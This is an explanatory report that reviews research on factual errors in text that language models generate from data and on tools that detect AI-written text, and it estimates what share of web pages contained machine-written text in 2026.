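In 2024 a language model also counted the errors, and it found 2.3 per text for GPT-3.5, more than the human checkers did. Comparing the two automatic counts suggests that errors per text fell by about three quarters between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, but the counts are only roughly comparable because the counting model changed too. Song and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ranked systems much as human checkers did, but a model can rank systems well and still miscount their errors. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models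 mark errors, and according to Dušek only about half the marks made by either were correct.

The best language models now restate short lists of facts very accurately. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models lists of one to nine facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Some lists were true, some contained swapped facts and some were fictional. The two largest models added unsupported information in only 0.6% to 0.7% of their texts, compared with about 4% to 13% for the smallest models. Models rarely overrode the data, but when one list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. An editor might welcome that correction, but the same habit would introduce errors if the data were right and the training text out of date. On a five-point scale of faithfulness to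 the data, texts based on false lists scored only about 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones.

Drawing conclusions from a table is harder than restating it. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) had four open models write one-sentence observations about Wikipedia tables too new to be in the models' training text. On a set balanced between sport, culture, politics and other topics, human checkers judged about a third of each model's sentences incorrect or misleading, with rates ranging from 22% to 53% depending on the model and topic. One model wrote that a film had won the most awards at a festival, although the table listed only that film's awards.

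In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) distinguished invented content from bad reasoning. They asked four open models for statements with words such as "all", "most" or "no" about tables of 15 rows, then tested each statement with code. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, referred only to things in the table, yet just 48.7% of its statements were true. Two newer models from OpenAI reached at least 90%. Telling Llama not to add anything would not have helped much, because its errors came from bad reasoning about what was in the table.

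The problem has therefore shrunk greatly since 2020, most of all for short, simple data. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better still, since these tests used them only as judges, if at all. But even 0.57 errors per text is a lot for a publisher that doesn't read its output. At that rate, 3,000 texts would contain about 1,700 errors. By the Associated Press's own figures, its templates would produce about 30 faulty stories in 3,000. The agency probably counted only mistakes that someone noticed, which would make the true gap smaller.

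### Letting rules fix the facts

Some systems try to combine the accuracy of rules with the fluency of a model. In a design shown in slides from Charles University in Prague, templates first turn each fact into a plain sentence. Neural models then put related sentences next to each other, merge them and shorten the result. According to the slides, this leaves "less space for semantic errors" because the models only edit. A model that merges two sentences about Reed and Shah could still swap their minutes.

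The check can also come at the end. In *XQDT* (2026), a model writes the text, and a second program lists any facts that seem to be missing or wrong. The model is then prompted to compare that list with the data, which is sensible because the second program can be mistaken, and to make the smallest change that corrects the errors.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) used a language model, Llama 3 70B, only to write rules in advance. These rules were thousands of short pieces of code that then produced the text. Human checkers compared 75 of the resulting texts with 75 that the same model had written directly. Minor false details, such as misspelt names, appeared in 4% of the rule-based texts and 8% of the direct ones, but major unsupported claims appeared in 13% of the rule-based texts (about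 ten) and 7% of the direct ones (about five). The sample is too small to make much of this difference, but it doesn't show that the rules were safer. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that some faults came from the rules and others from example texts that the model had made up for training.

Rules are easier to repair, however. A programmer needed three minutes on average to fix a faulty rule, and the fix lasts, whereas a new prompt may not stop a model from repeating a mistake. Lango and Dušek (2025) later had several language models design, write and test such a program together without any human-written examples (*LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*).

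Better wording doesn't necessarily help readers. Dušek describes a seven-week trial in which 82 participants used a chatbot for nutrition advice. One version used only rules, another had a language model rephrase the answers, and a third had a model conduct the counselling within a strict structure. The versions with a model had done well in earlier quality tests, but Dušek reports no difference between them and the rules-only version in the trial. The groups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

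### What each method costs

There are few figures for what an article costs to produce by each method, but Warczyński and colleagues measured computing time. Their finished rules produced all the test texts in 3 seconds on one ordinary processor. Llama 3 70B took 6,360 seconds on a much more expensive graphics processor to write the same set directly. Writing the first 3,408 rules had taken almost seven hours on two such processors, so the rules save computing time only if they are used to produce a lot of text of the same kind.

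For a publisher that cares about accuracy, checking a generated story may cost more than generating it. Thomson and Reiter put the cost of checking one 300-word story at about $30, plus half an hour of a researcher's time. The $30 paid for three checkers, who each needed about 25 minutes. A single checker would be cheaper, but someone who can spend 25 minutes checking a short match report could perhaps have written it in that time.

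Language models can do some of the checking. Dušek reports that models given the source data agree with human checkers more closely than the checkers agree with one another. They are less reliable at finding mistakes in finished articles. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026), a study by employees of the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, tested this on realistic examples of the errors journalists make. GPT-5.4 scored 52% on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Publishers can therefore automate much of the checking when they start from a table, but they still need a person to look things up when they start from a title.

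## How can a machine-written page be recognised?

Most AI-generated pages carry no label or stray formatting marks, so readers can judge only by the wording. In controlled tests, ordinary readers do about as well as chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier results: 4,600 participants in six experiments were right about personal profiles 50% to 52% of the time, readers of poems were right 46.6% of the time, and training raised accuracy in another study only to about 55%. In a test of academic writing listed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, 63 lecturers did slightly better, recognising 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

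*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news. In the study, 1,054 people rated news fragments on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average rating for each of six language models was near the middle, and fragments by human writers scored no differently. But about 98% of the fragments were AI-generated, which probably leaves only about fifty judgments of human writing, and the newest of the six models dates from 2024.

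Some people can recognise machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge batches of 60 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four readers who never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles, but they also flagged about half of the human ones, and they were confident. Five readers who often used such models to write or edit caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

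The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and thought that people write more grammatically than models do. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

Five readers are too few to show how common this skill is, especially since Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled the first, who had done very well. The skill also doesn't always carry over to new models. One of the five had caught at least 87% of the AI articles in earlier batches but only 17% of those from o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study. Using AI a lot may not be enough, since *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found no link between how often participants used language models and how well they detected AI text. *Is Human-Like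 Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) adds that seeing more AI text online doesn't improve detection. Working closely on the wording does seem to help.

### Binoculars: measuring predictability

Detectors of AI-generated text are of little use for template reports, because people wrote the sentences in them. A search for repeated phrases can often find these reports.

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. It runs a language model over the text and records the probability the model gives to each word. If most of the words are likely, the text has low perplexity. AI-generated text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly generate likely words.

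Perplexity alone is misleading, because some subjects are less predictable than others. An AI-generated story about an odd subject may contain more unlikely words than a human-written recipe. Binoculars, a free detector from 2024, allows for this by dividing by a cross-perplexity, which compares the predictions of two related language models:

> score = log(perplexity under one model) ÷ log(cross-perplexity between the two models)

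One detection score is a fraction. The numerator is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability that a language model gives to each word the writer chose. The denominator uses every word that could have come next at each point. It averages −log of the probability that one model gives to each of these words, weighted by another model's probabilities. This measures how unpredictable the next word should be, whatever the writer chose. A low score means that the writer's choices were more predictable than the context required, which suggests that a language model wrote the text.

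After the words "Skies will be mostly" in a forecast, both models might give "cloudy" a probability of 0.65, "clear" 0.20 and "overcast" 0.15. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.43 for "cloudy", 1.61 for "clear" and 1.90 for "overcast", and the probability-weighted average is 0.89. Dividing a word's value by this average gives a score of about 0.5 for "cloudy" and 2.1 for "overcast". A single word is almost no evidence of authorship, so Binoculars averages the numerator and the denominator over the whole text before dividing. Under one standard cut-off, a text that scores below 0.902 counts as AI-generated.

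The averages are less reliable for short texts because they cover fewer words. In one set of tests that He and Govindan cite, Binoculars missed 4% of AI texts of 256 words and word fragments, but 20% of those half as long. Binoculars can also mistake famous human writing for AI text. It flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because the Bible appears so often in language models' training data that they can predict every word of it.

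### Pangram: learning from examples

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. The company's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how an early version was trained. The company started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or before. For some of these, it had language models write a "mirror", a text of the same kind on the same subject. For an essay, a model suggested a title and then wrote a new essay with it. Because the two texts match in subject, the network has to learn differences in how they are written.

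Most such pairs are easy to tell apart, and after a while adding more of them stops improving the network. Emi and Spero therefore ran the half-trained classifier over the large pool of human documents and picked out those it wrongly flagged. They added these to the training set, with new mirrors, and trained the classifier again. This reduced false positives by concentrating the training on the human writing that looks most like AI writing.

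Pangram splits a text into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a label such as human, mixed or AI. By the company's own figures, a recent version wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts, or about 4 in 100,000, and misses 0.34% of AI texts (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*).

Outside tests of Pangram are broadly favourable. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared four detectors and found that Pangram made no errors on texts of more than 50 words in any of the five languages tested. Binoculars could not separate human from AI text in Japanese, and it missed more AI text when page code surrounded it. These tests were small, with 20 human and 20 AI texts for each length. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, reports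 that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English. One co-author, Emi, works for Pangram. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, so the test can't confirm the company's much lower figure.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran another commercial detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 news articles, half of which an older version of Pangram had labelled human-written and half AI-generated. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, only Pangram had labelled the article AI-generated, and nobody knows which detector was right.

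Critics have also said that detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language. Emi and Spero report no false positives in 91 essays from an English test for foreign students, and a rate of 0.09% in 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. Text in less common languages is harder to classify. In a Kazakh test, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that false flags fell from 76 to 8 per 1,000 human passages once the researchers set the detector's threshold using local human writing.

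Classifying edited text depends as much on how AI writing is defined as on a detector's accuracy. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, and in the lightest edits they tested, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels text "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. Its documentation also excludes AI translations and lists of references, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out, although translated pages are common on the web.

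### Asking a chatbot, and watermarks

People often ask a chatbot whether a text is AI-generated, a method that worked poorly until recently. In tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55% at identifying who wrote the prose, and GPT-5.2, from 2025, scored 75%. The best model of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 94%. Another current model, Gemini 4 Carbon, caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, matching the detector Pangram, and flagged one of the 9,687 human documents as AI-generated.

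These models can also list the passages behind a verdict, which a trained classifier usually can't. They can be cheaper too. Checking 1,000 documents of about 750 words each cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard price. The result still depends on the model and the prompt, so a casual question to an older chatbot gives a much less reliable answer.

A watermark is added while a model generates the text. At each step, a secret rule splits the possible next words into two groups and makes one group slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows the rule can count the favoured words. If each group makes up half of the choices, a 200-word text without a watermark will contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7 or so, and 140 would be very unlikely by chance. This could be more accurate than guessing from style, but it works only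 if the company that runs the model takes part. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), OpenAI has not released such a tool, saying it might stigmatise people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers. Dolezal and colleagues doubt that laws requiring watermarks will be enough, because they are easy to get around. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since it may come from a model that never adds one.

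### From flags to percentages

If AI text is rare, many of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its error rate is small. Suppose that 5% of sites are AI-generated, and that a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of human sites. Out of 10,000 sites, it flags the 500 AI-generated ones and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about one in six of its flags is wrong. With this example, He and Govindan explain why they wanted a much lower false positive rate. If 20% of sites were AI-generated, only about one in 26 of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

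Someone who wants to know how common AI text is, rather than who wrote a particular page, can correct for such errors. Call the flagged share q, the false positive rate FPR, and the share of AI text that the detector catches TPR, for true positive rate. The flags consist of AI pages that the detector caught and human pages that it got wrong:

> q = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Rearranging gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

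> prevalence = (q − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In one set of tests, Binoculars had a false positive rate close to 3% and a true positive rate close to 73%. If a detector with rates of 3% and 73% flags 20% of pages, the estimated share of machine-written pages is (0.20 − 0.03) ÷ (0.73 − 0.03), or about 24%. The table also gives estimates for two other flagged shares and for a detector that catches only 40% of machine-written pages.

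| Flagged share | Prevalence if the detector catches 73% | Prevalence if it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| 20% | 24.3% | 45.9% |

When the detector catches 73% of AI text, the raw count is too high if AI text is rare, because many of the flags are false, and too low if it is common, because the detector misses so much. The 40% column is more worrying, because if a detector catches fewer texts than its users believe, the true share could be nearly twice their estimate, and they couldn't tell this from the flags.

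### Judging a site from 15 pages

DeGenTWeb, the system that He and Govindan built, reduces errors by judging several pages of a site together. It first extracts the main text of each page, leaving out menus and footers. It then discards pages that are not in English, are shorter than 200 tokens (words or word fragments), consist mainly of lists, or mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site. If 15 pages remain, it runs Binoculars on each.

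The 15 scores are then reduced to nine cut-offs, below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the pages fall. A simple classifier multiplies each cut-off by a weight, adds up the results and labels the site according to the total. Binoculars may score a few pages wrongly, but it is unlikely to get most of them wrong if one source produced the whole site.

To set the weights and test the result, He and Govindan needed sites whose authorship they knew. For human writing they used 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had archived in October 2014. For AI writing they took 1,172 such sites and had one of eight language models replace the main text of every page. They trained the classifier on half of the sites, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 30 times with different halves. In nine out of ten trials, the classifier wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human sites and missed at most 1.5%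 of the AI ones. It missed slightly more of the sites from the two commercial website builders (2.2% and 2.6%).

Most of the improvement came from using several pages per site, since a version that looked at only one missed 15.2% of AI-generated sites. At these error rates, and with 5% of sites AI-generated, only about one flag in 45 would be wrong. But the method can't be used on most sites. He and Govindan drew nearly 1.3 million at random from Common Crawl, and only 117,069 (about 9%) had enough suitable pages.

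After the website builder Wix overhauled its software in September 2026, He and Govindan created 67 new sites with it, and the detector DeGenTWeb missed all of them. They then tested DeGenTWeb on seven sites from each of nine language models released in 2026. It missed every site from five of the models: Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. It also missed most of the sites from Claude Sonnet 5.5, but did much better with MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

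The cause was Binoculars, not the method of combining pages. The median page on the older Wix sites had scored 0.86, below the usual cut-off, while the median on the new ones was 0.97, which is typical of human writing. Binoculars compares a text with the predictions of two small Falcon models from 2023, and models of that age apparently can no longer predict the newest models' text well. When He and Govindan used Pangram instead of Binoculars, DeGenTWeb identified all 67 sites. Pangram also classified 1,320 individual pages correctly, half of them new Wix posts and half pages from 2014. Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5% of these pages even with the best possible cut-off.

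He and Govindan could not afford Pangram for the main study. Pangram charges for each text it checks, and checking the 1,320 pages cost about $100. At that rate, 100,000 sites with 15 pages each would cost more than $100,000. Binoculars is free apart from rented computing time, which came to about $300 for the same number of sites. They therefore kept Binoculars and describe their counts as lower bounds. That description is reasonable for the total, but their figures for recent months are hard to compare with earlier ones because Binoculars got worse at detecting machine-written text as language models improved.

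### Measuring mistakes on old pages

Pangram also offers a smaller open model that researchers can run themselves. Pew Research Center used it and compared its labels with the commercial version's on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96% of pages, partly because both label most pages human. Their agreement score was 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pew Research Center warns against treating the result for a single page as definitive.

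Visokay and colleagues also used the open model, along with Binoculars for pages with English text, and tried to measure how often each detector was wrong on real web pages. Common Crawl's archive includes 30 scans from 2019 to 2021, when few people were publishing text from language models, so Visokay and colleagues treat nearly every flag on those pages as a mistake. The table shows the share of English-only pages that each detector wrongly flagged.

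| Pages from 2019 to 2021 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Short pages (500–900 characters) | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Long pages (1,800 characters or more) | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Visokay and colleagues set both detectors to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection, but the detectors flagged real pages at three to four and a half times that rate. The open Pangram model flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Its mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that it was reacting to the sites' standard wording rather than to their articles. Pew Research Center found that the same model flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, probably because Pew used a different threshold and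 mix of pages.

Some of those early flags could have been correct, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 already existed. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. Dolezal and colleagues found that an earlier version of Pangram could not detect text from two of OpenAI's older models, which weakens the check slightly, but there was probably too little such text on the web for this to matter much.

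Old pages can't show how much AI text a detector misses, so Visokay and colleagues measured this on test collections of known AI text. In English, the open Pangram model caught 66% to 100% of the AI text, depending on the collection, and Binoculars caught 36% to 73%. In other languages, the Pangram model caught only 36%. The researchers left out collections that overlapped with the Pangram model's training data, because its near-perfect scores there would have made the final estimate of AI text about 20% too low.

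The last step is a more elaborate form of the correction above. It uses separate false positive rates for different languages, page lengths, types of address and levels of prominence among linked sites, rather than one rate for the whole web. It estimates these rates together with the prevalence in each group, and uses results from similar groups to make the estimates for groups with few pages more stable. It also allows the error rates to change once after 2021. The result is a range of plausible values, which is wider when the error rates are less certain.

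This calculation deals well with false positives. The share of AI text that detectors catch is much less certain, because nobody has a large sample of recent web pages known to be AI-generated. If detectors catch less text from newer models, the number of flags falls, just as it would if people published less AI text. The calculation can separate these two causes only if the share caught has not changed much, and the sites missed in DeGenTWeb make that doubtful for Binoculars.

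The fitted model implies that Binoculars flagged AI pages about as often as human ones, with a difference of −6 to +4 percentage points depending on the kind of page. The simple correction divides by this difference, and a detector for which it is close to zero gives almost no information. The estimates therefore depend mostly on the open Pangram model, and the published range for the whole web, only about 1.5 percentage points wide, is probably too narrow.

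## How much of the web is machine-written?

Estimates for 2026 range from 10% to about 50%, mainly because researchers counted different things. Some looked at every page online at a given time, while others looked only at new pages. The highest estimate, from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only newly published articles. All of the studies in the table draw on the Common Crawl archive and try to count text that a language model generated or edited.

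| Study | What it counted | Sample | Date | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text | 5.1 million pages from 71 scans since 2019 | August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for pages with English | 23.6% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages | 10,000 pages per scan | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
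| Pew Research Center | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | The dated pages in the same scan | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | 55,400 articles published since 2020 | January to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 49.9% |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | Sites consisting mostly of AI-generated English prose | 2,839 sites new to the sample | January to July 2026 | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | 20.9% |

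The figure from He, Govindan and colleagues covers sites that had recently appeared, because they date each site by its earliest page in their sample, although they describe it as the share of sites archived between January and July 2026. Across all 117,069 sites in the sample, archived between 2020 and 2026, the share was 7.3%. Each site counts once, whether it has fifteen suitable pages or thousands. The share among new sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in early 2025 and then fell. The researchers suspect it fell because publishers had moved to newer models, whose text Binoculars often misses. That seems more likely than a real decline, since none of the other studies found one of that size.

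The site count can also miss older sites that have only partly switched to AI. He, Govindan and colleagues examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 4,774 of them (14%), the later pages looked much more like AI text than the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, an average of only 334 sites passed the same test, so chance can't explain the result.

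Pew Research Center's higher figure, 35%, covers a small part of the web, because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code. Dolezal and colleagues also arrived at 35%, for new websites in mid-2025. If Pew's 35% applied to undated pages as well, only about 29% of English pages could be newer than ChatGPT, because 35% of 29% is 10%, Pew's lower figure. Either most of the archive is older than ChatGPT, or new pages without a date contain less AI text. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, because blog posts usually have dates and contact pages usually don't.

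Graphite was even more selective, taking only pages of at least 100 words with a date and a hidden label that identifies the page to search engines as an article. Site owners who add this label probably care about search traffic, and they may use AI more than other site owners do. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed most of it to AI or, in GPTZero's case, classified it as AI or mixed. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject, but it published each detector's result for every article, and all three detectors showed a similar trend.

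### Why two studies of English pages disagree

Pew Research Center found AI text on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. A month later, Visokay and colleagues found it on 32.8% of pages entirely in English. Both used Common Crawl and the same free detector, so the gap is surprisingly large. A month of growth accounts for less than one percentage point. Pew drew its pages at random. Visokay and colleagues took extra pages from well-linked sites but then weighted each group by its true size, so the difference in sampling shouldn't matter much either.

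A more important difference is which pages each study counts. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with less than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which left 58% of archived pages. Pew mentions no minimum length, so its total presumably includes pages that contain little more than a menu or a login form. If 58% of English pages also pass the filter, and all the AI text is on those pages, Pew's 10% becomes about 17% of the pages that pass (10 ÷ 0.58).

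The two teams also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues first extracted the main text of each page. Pew Research Center used the archive's plain-text copy of each page, which leaves out code and images but generally keeps menus and footers. A short AI-generated article with a long menu may therefore have scored as mostly human in Pew's analysis.

The detector scores each text from 0 for human to 1 for AI. Pew counted pages that scored at least 0.2, a cut-off chosen to match the commercial detector Pangram 3.3. Visokay and colleagues evidently used a lower cut-off, since it wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages, compared with about 1% for Pew's. They then corrected for false flags and missed AI text, while Pew reported its results without correction.

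That correction can't explain the whole gap. With 10% of pages flagged and a false positive rate of 1%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence of 32.8% only if the detector catches 28% of AI text. Even after the adjustment for short pages, the detector would have to miss half of it. This is hard to believe, because Pew's cut-off gives roughly the same total as the commercial detector, which misses far less than half in most tests.

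Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they counted every page and did not extract the main text. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but it is three to nine percentage points higher. Pew's stricter threshold probably explains some of the gap. Pew may also have included pages that mix English with another language, which contain less AI text. Running both thresholds on the same recent pages would show how much the threshold matters.

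Error in the higher estimate may also explain part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues report that the share of all pages with AI text rose by 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026, to 23.6%. That implies a share of 1.9% in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, when there was hardly any such text online. About two of the 23.6 points are therefore probably false positives that the correction failed to remove.

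The final figure also depends on the assumption that the detectors' error rates changed once after 2021 and then stayed the same. Most other versions of the calculation gave between 22.3% and 24.2%. But in a small trial that let the false positive rate drift from scan to scan, the result ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift the researchers allowed. The flags alone can't show whether there is more AI text or the detector is flagging more human writing, as it might if people picked up the style of chatbots.

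On this evidence, somewhere between a sixth and a third of English pages with a reasonable amount of text contain AI writing. The rise itself is much less doubtful, because some evidence for it does not depend on a detector. Pew Research Center counted wording and punctuation typical of language models on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Em dashes rose from about 6 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11 in early 2026. A group of words common in model output, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000, although nearly all of this increase came by early 2024. People can imitate this style too, so the counts support the trend but don't show what percentage of pages contain AI writing.

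### How a steady half of new pages raises the total

Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new English articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The plateau probably didn't occur because detectors missed newer models' writing, since each of the three detectors missed less than 5% of test articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that people had edited.

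Visokay and colleagues, however, found that growth in the share of all pages had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. The two findings are compatible because new pages keep replacing pages from before ChatGPT.

Suppose the web has 1,000 pages, of which 120 are AI-generated. Each year a quarter of the pages disappear, regardless of who wrote them, and 250 new ones replace them. Half of the new pages are AI-generated.

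| Year | AI pages at the start | AI pages that disappear | New AI pages | AI pages at the end | Share at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 30 | 125 | 215 | 21.5% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 215 | 54 | 125 | 286 | 28.6% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 286 | 72 | 125 | 339 | 33.9% | 5.3 |

The AI share of new pages stays at 50% throughout, yet the share of all pages nearly triples in three years. The rule behind the table is:

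> yearly rise = share of pages replaced × (AI share of new pages − AI share of all pages)

In the first year, the machine-written share rises by 25% × (50% − 12%), or 9.5 percentage points. It stops rising only when it reaches 50%, the share among new pages.

The average rise over the first two years is 8.3 points, close to the 8.1 that Visokay and colleagues measured. But the 25% replacement rate is an assumption that makes the example fit, and none of these studies measured the real rate.

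The example explains why the total kept rising, but it doesn't fully explain why it rose faster. If pages are replaced at a constant rate, growth slows once the AI share of new articles levels off. Between early 2023 and early 2025, that share averaged perhaps a third, while the AI share of all pages averaged about 6%. A rise of 4.6 points a year then implies that about 17% of pages were replaced annually. The later rise of 8.1 points implies about 25%. Unless pages started being replaced much faster, AI text must also have been spreading in places that Graphite did not cover.

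Growth may have continued on pages other than English articles. Visokay and colleagues found that growth on pages mixing English with another language increased from 2.7 to 9.2 points a year. They also count pages that a model has only edited, while Graphite leaves out most articles with a small amount of AI text. AI editing may have kept spreading after fully generated articles levelled off.

Website owners may also be rewriting old pages with AI. In Graphite's sample, Pangram classified 1.8% of articles dated between January 2020 and November 2022 as mostly AI, which Graphite treats as false positives. But in Visokay and colleagues' test, a newer version of Pangram flagged almost none of the pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. The different versions of Pangram and types of page could explain the gap, but so could Graphite's reliance on the dates printed on the articles. An owner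 can replace an article with an AI-generated version and leave the old date in place.

### Where AI text is concentrated

An average of 24% hides large differences between kinds of page. The table gives the estimates by Visokay and colleagues for August 2026.

| Pages | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| **Language** | |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
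| **Address ending** | |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| **Links from other sites** | |
| Best-linked tier | 11.6% |
| Least-linked tier | 27.5% |
| **Length** | |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| 150 to 299 words | 16.7% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The gap in machine-written share between English-only pages and pages with no English grew from less than one percentage point in February 2023 to nearly 16 points in August 2026. Its exact size is uncertain because the researchers had only one detector for pages without English, and they could test it in only a few languages and only on text from models of around 2023. Other reasonable versions of their calculation put the non-English share between 13.3% and 18.4%. That share combines French and Japanese with languages that have far fewer pages, so it can't be applied to any single language.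 A page can also count as bilingual just because its menu or footer is in another language.

Pew Research Center found the same order among address endings, but lower shares. In early 2026 it flagged 9.4% of English .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The estimate by Visokay and colleagues is about three times as high for .com but more than seven times as high for .gov. Different page filters alone would not explain such unequal ratios. Pew's .gov result rests on about five flagged pages out of 669, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. The higher estimate has a problem too, because the same calculation already gave .gov pages a share of 1.8% in December 2021. AI text is clearly rare on American government sites, but neither estimate is precise.

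Government and university sites also differ from commercial ones in language, page length and links, so Visokay and colleagues recalculated the shares as if every address ending had the same mix of pages. The .com share fell to 26.4% and the .gov share rose to 7.5%. Most of the gap remained, but the .gov figure now relied heavily on the model's predictions for types of page that government sites rarely have.

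The researchers also ranked sites by links using PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. The top tier consists of roughly 900 domains (site addresses), including Wikimedia, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union. The lowest tier contains 90% of all domains. The two lowest tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. Together they hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since December 2021.

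The two lowest tiers contributed 17.1 of the 21.7 percentage points of that increase, and 15.7 of those points came from a higher AI share within the tiers. Little of the increase came from growth in the number of pages on obscure sites. The best-linked sites have also changed, and their AI share of 11.6% is higher than that of American newspapers, where an audit found AI text in about 9% of articles in the summer of 2025, although the two studies used different methods.

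Readers probably encounter AI text less often than the 24% average suggests, because it is less common on well-linked sites. PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. Averaged over all the scans, that person would spend about 30% of the time on the top tier, which holds 4% of the pages. Real readers mostly arrive through search engines, apps and bookmarks, so this is only a rough guide to what they see.

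The difference by length is less certain than it looks in the table. Detectors tend to miss more AI text on short pages, but the calculation assumes that they catch the same share at every length. Pages under 150 words may therefore contain more AI text than the estimated 15.2%.

### The forecast of 90% by 2026

*Facing reality?* (2022), a report by the European Union's police agency, Europol, gives a far higher number. It says experts estimated that "as much as 90 %" of online content might be synthetically generated by 2026. Its only source for this estimate is a 2020 book on deepfakes by Nina Schick. The report doesn't explain how the estimate was made, or whether 90% refers to pages, files or hours of video.

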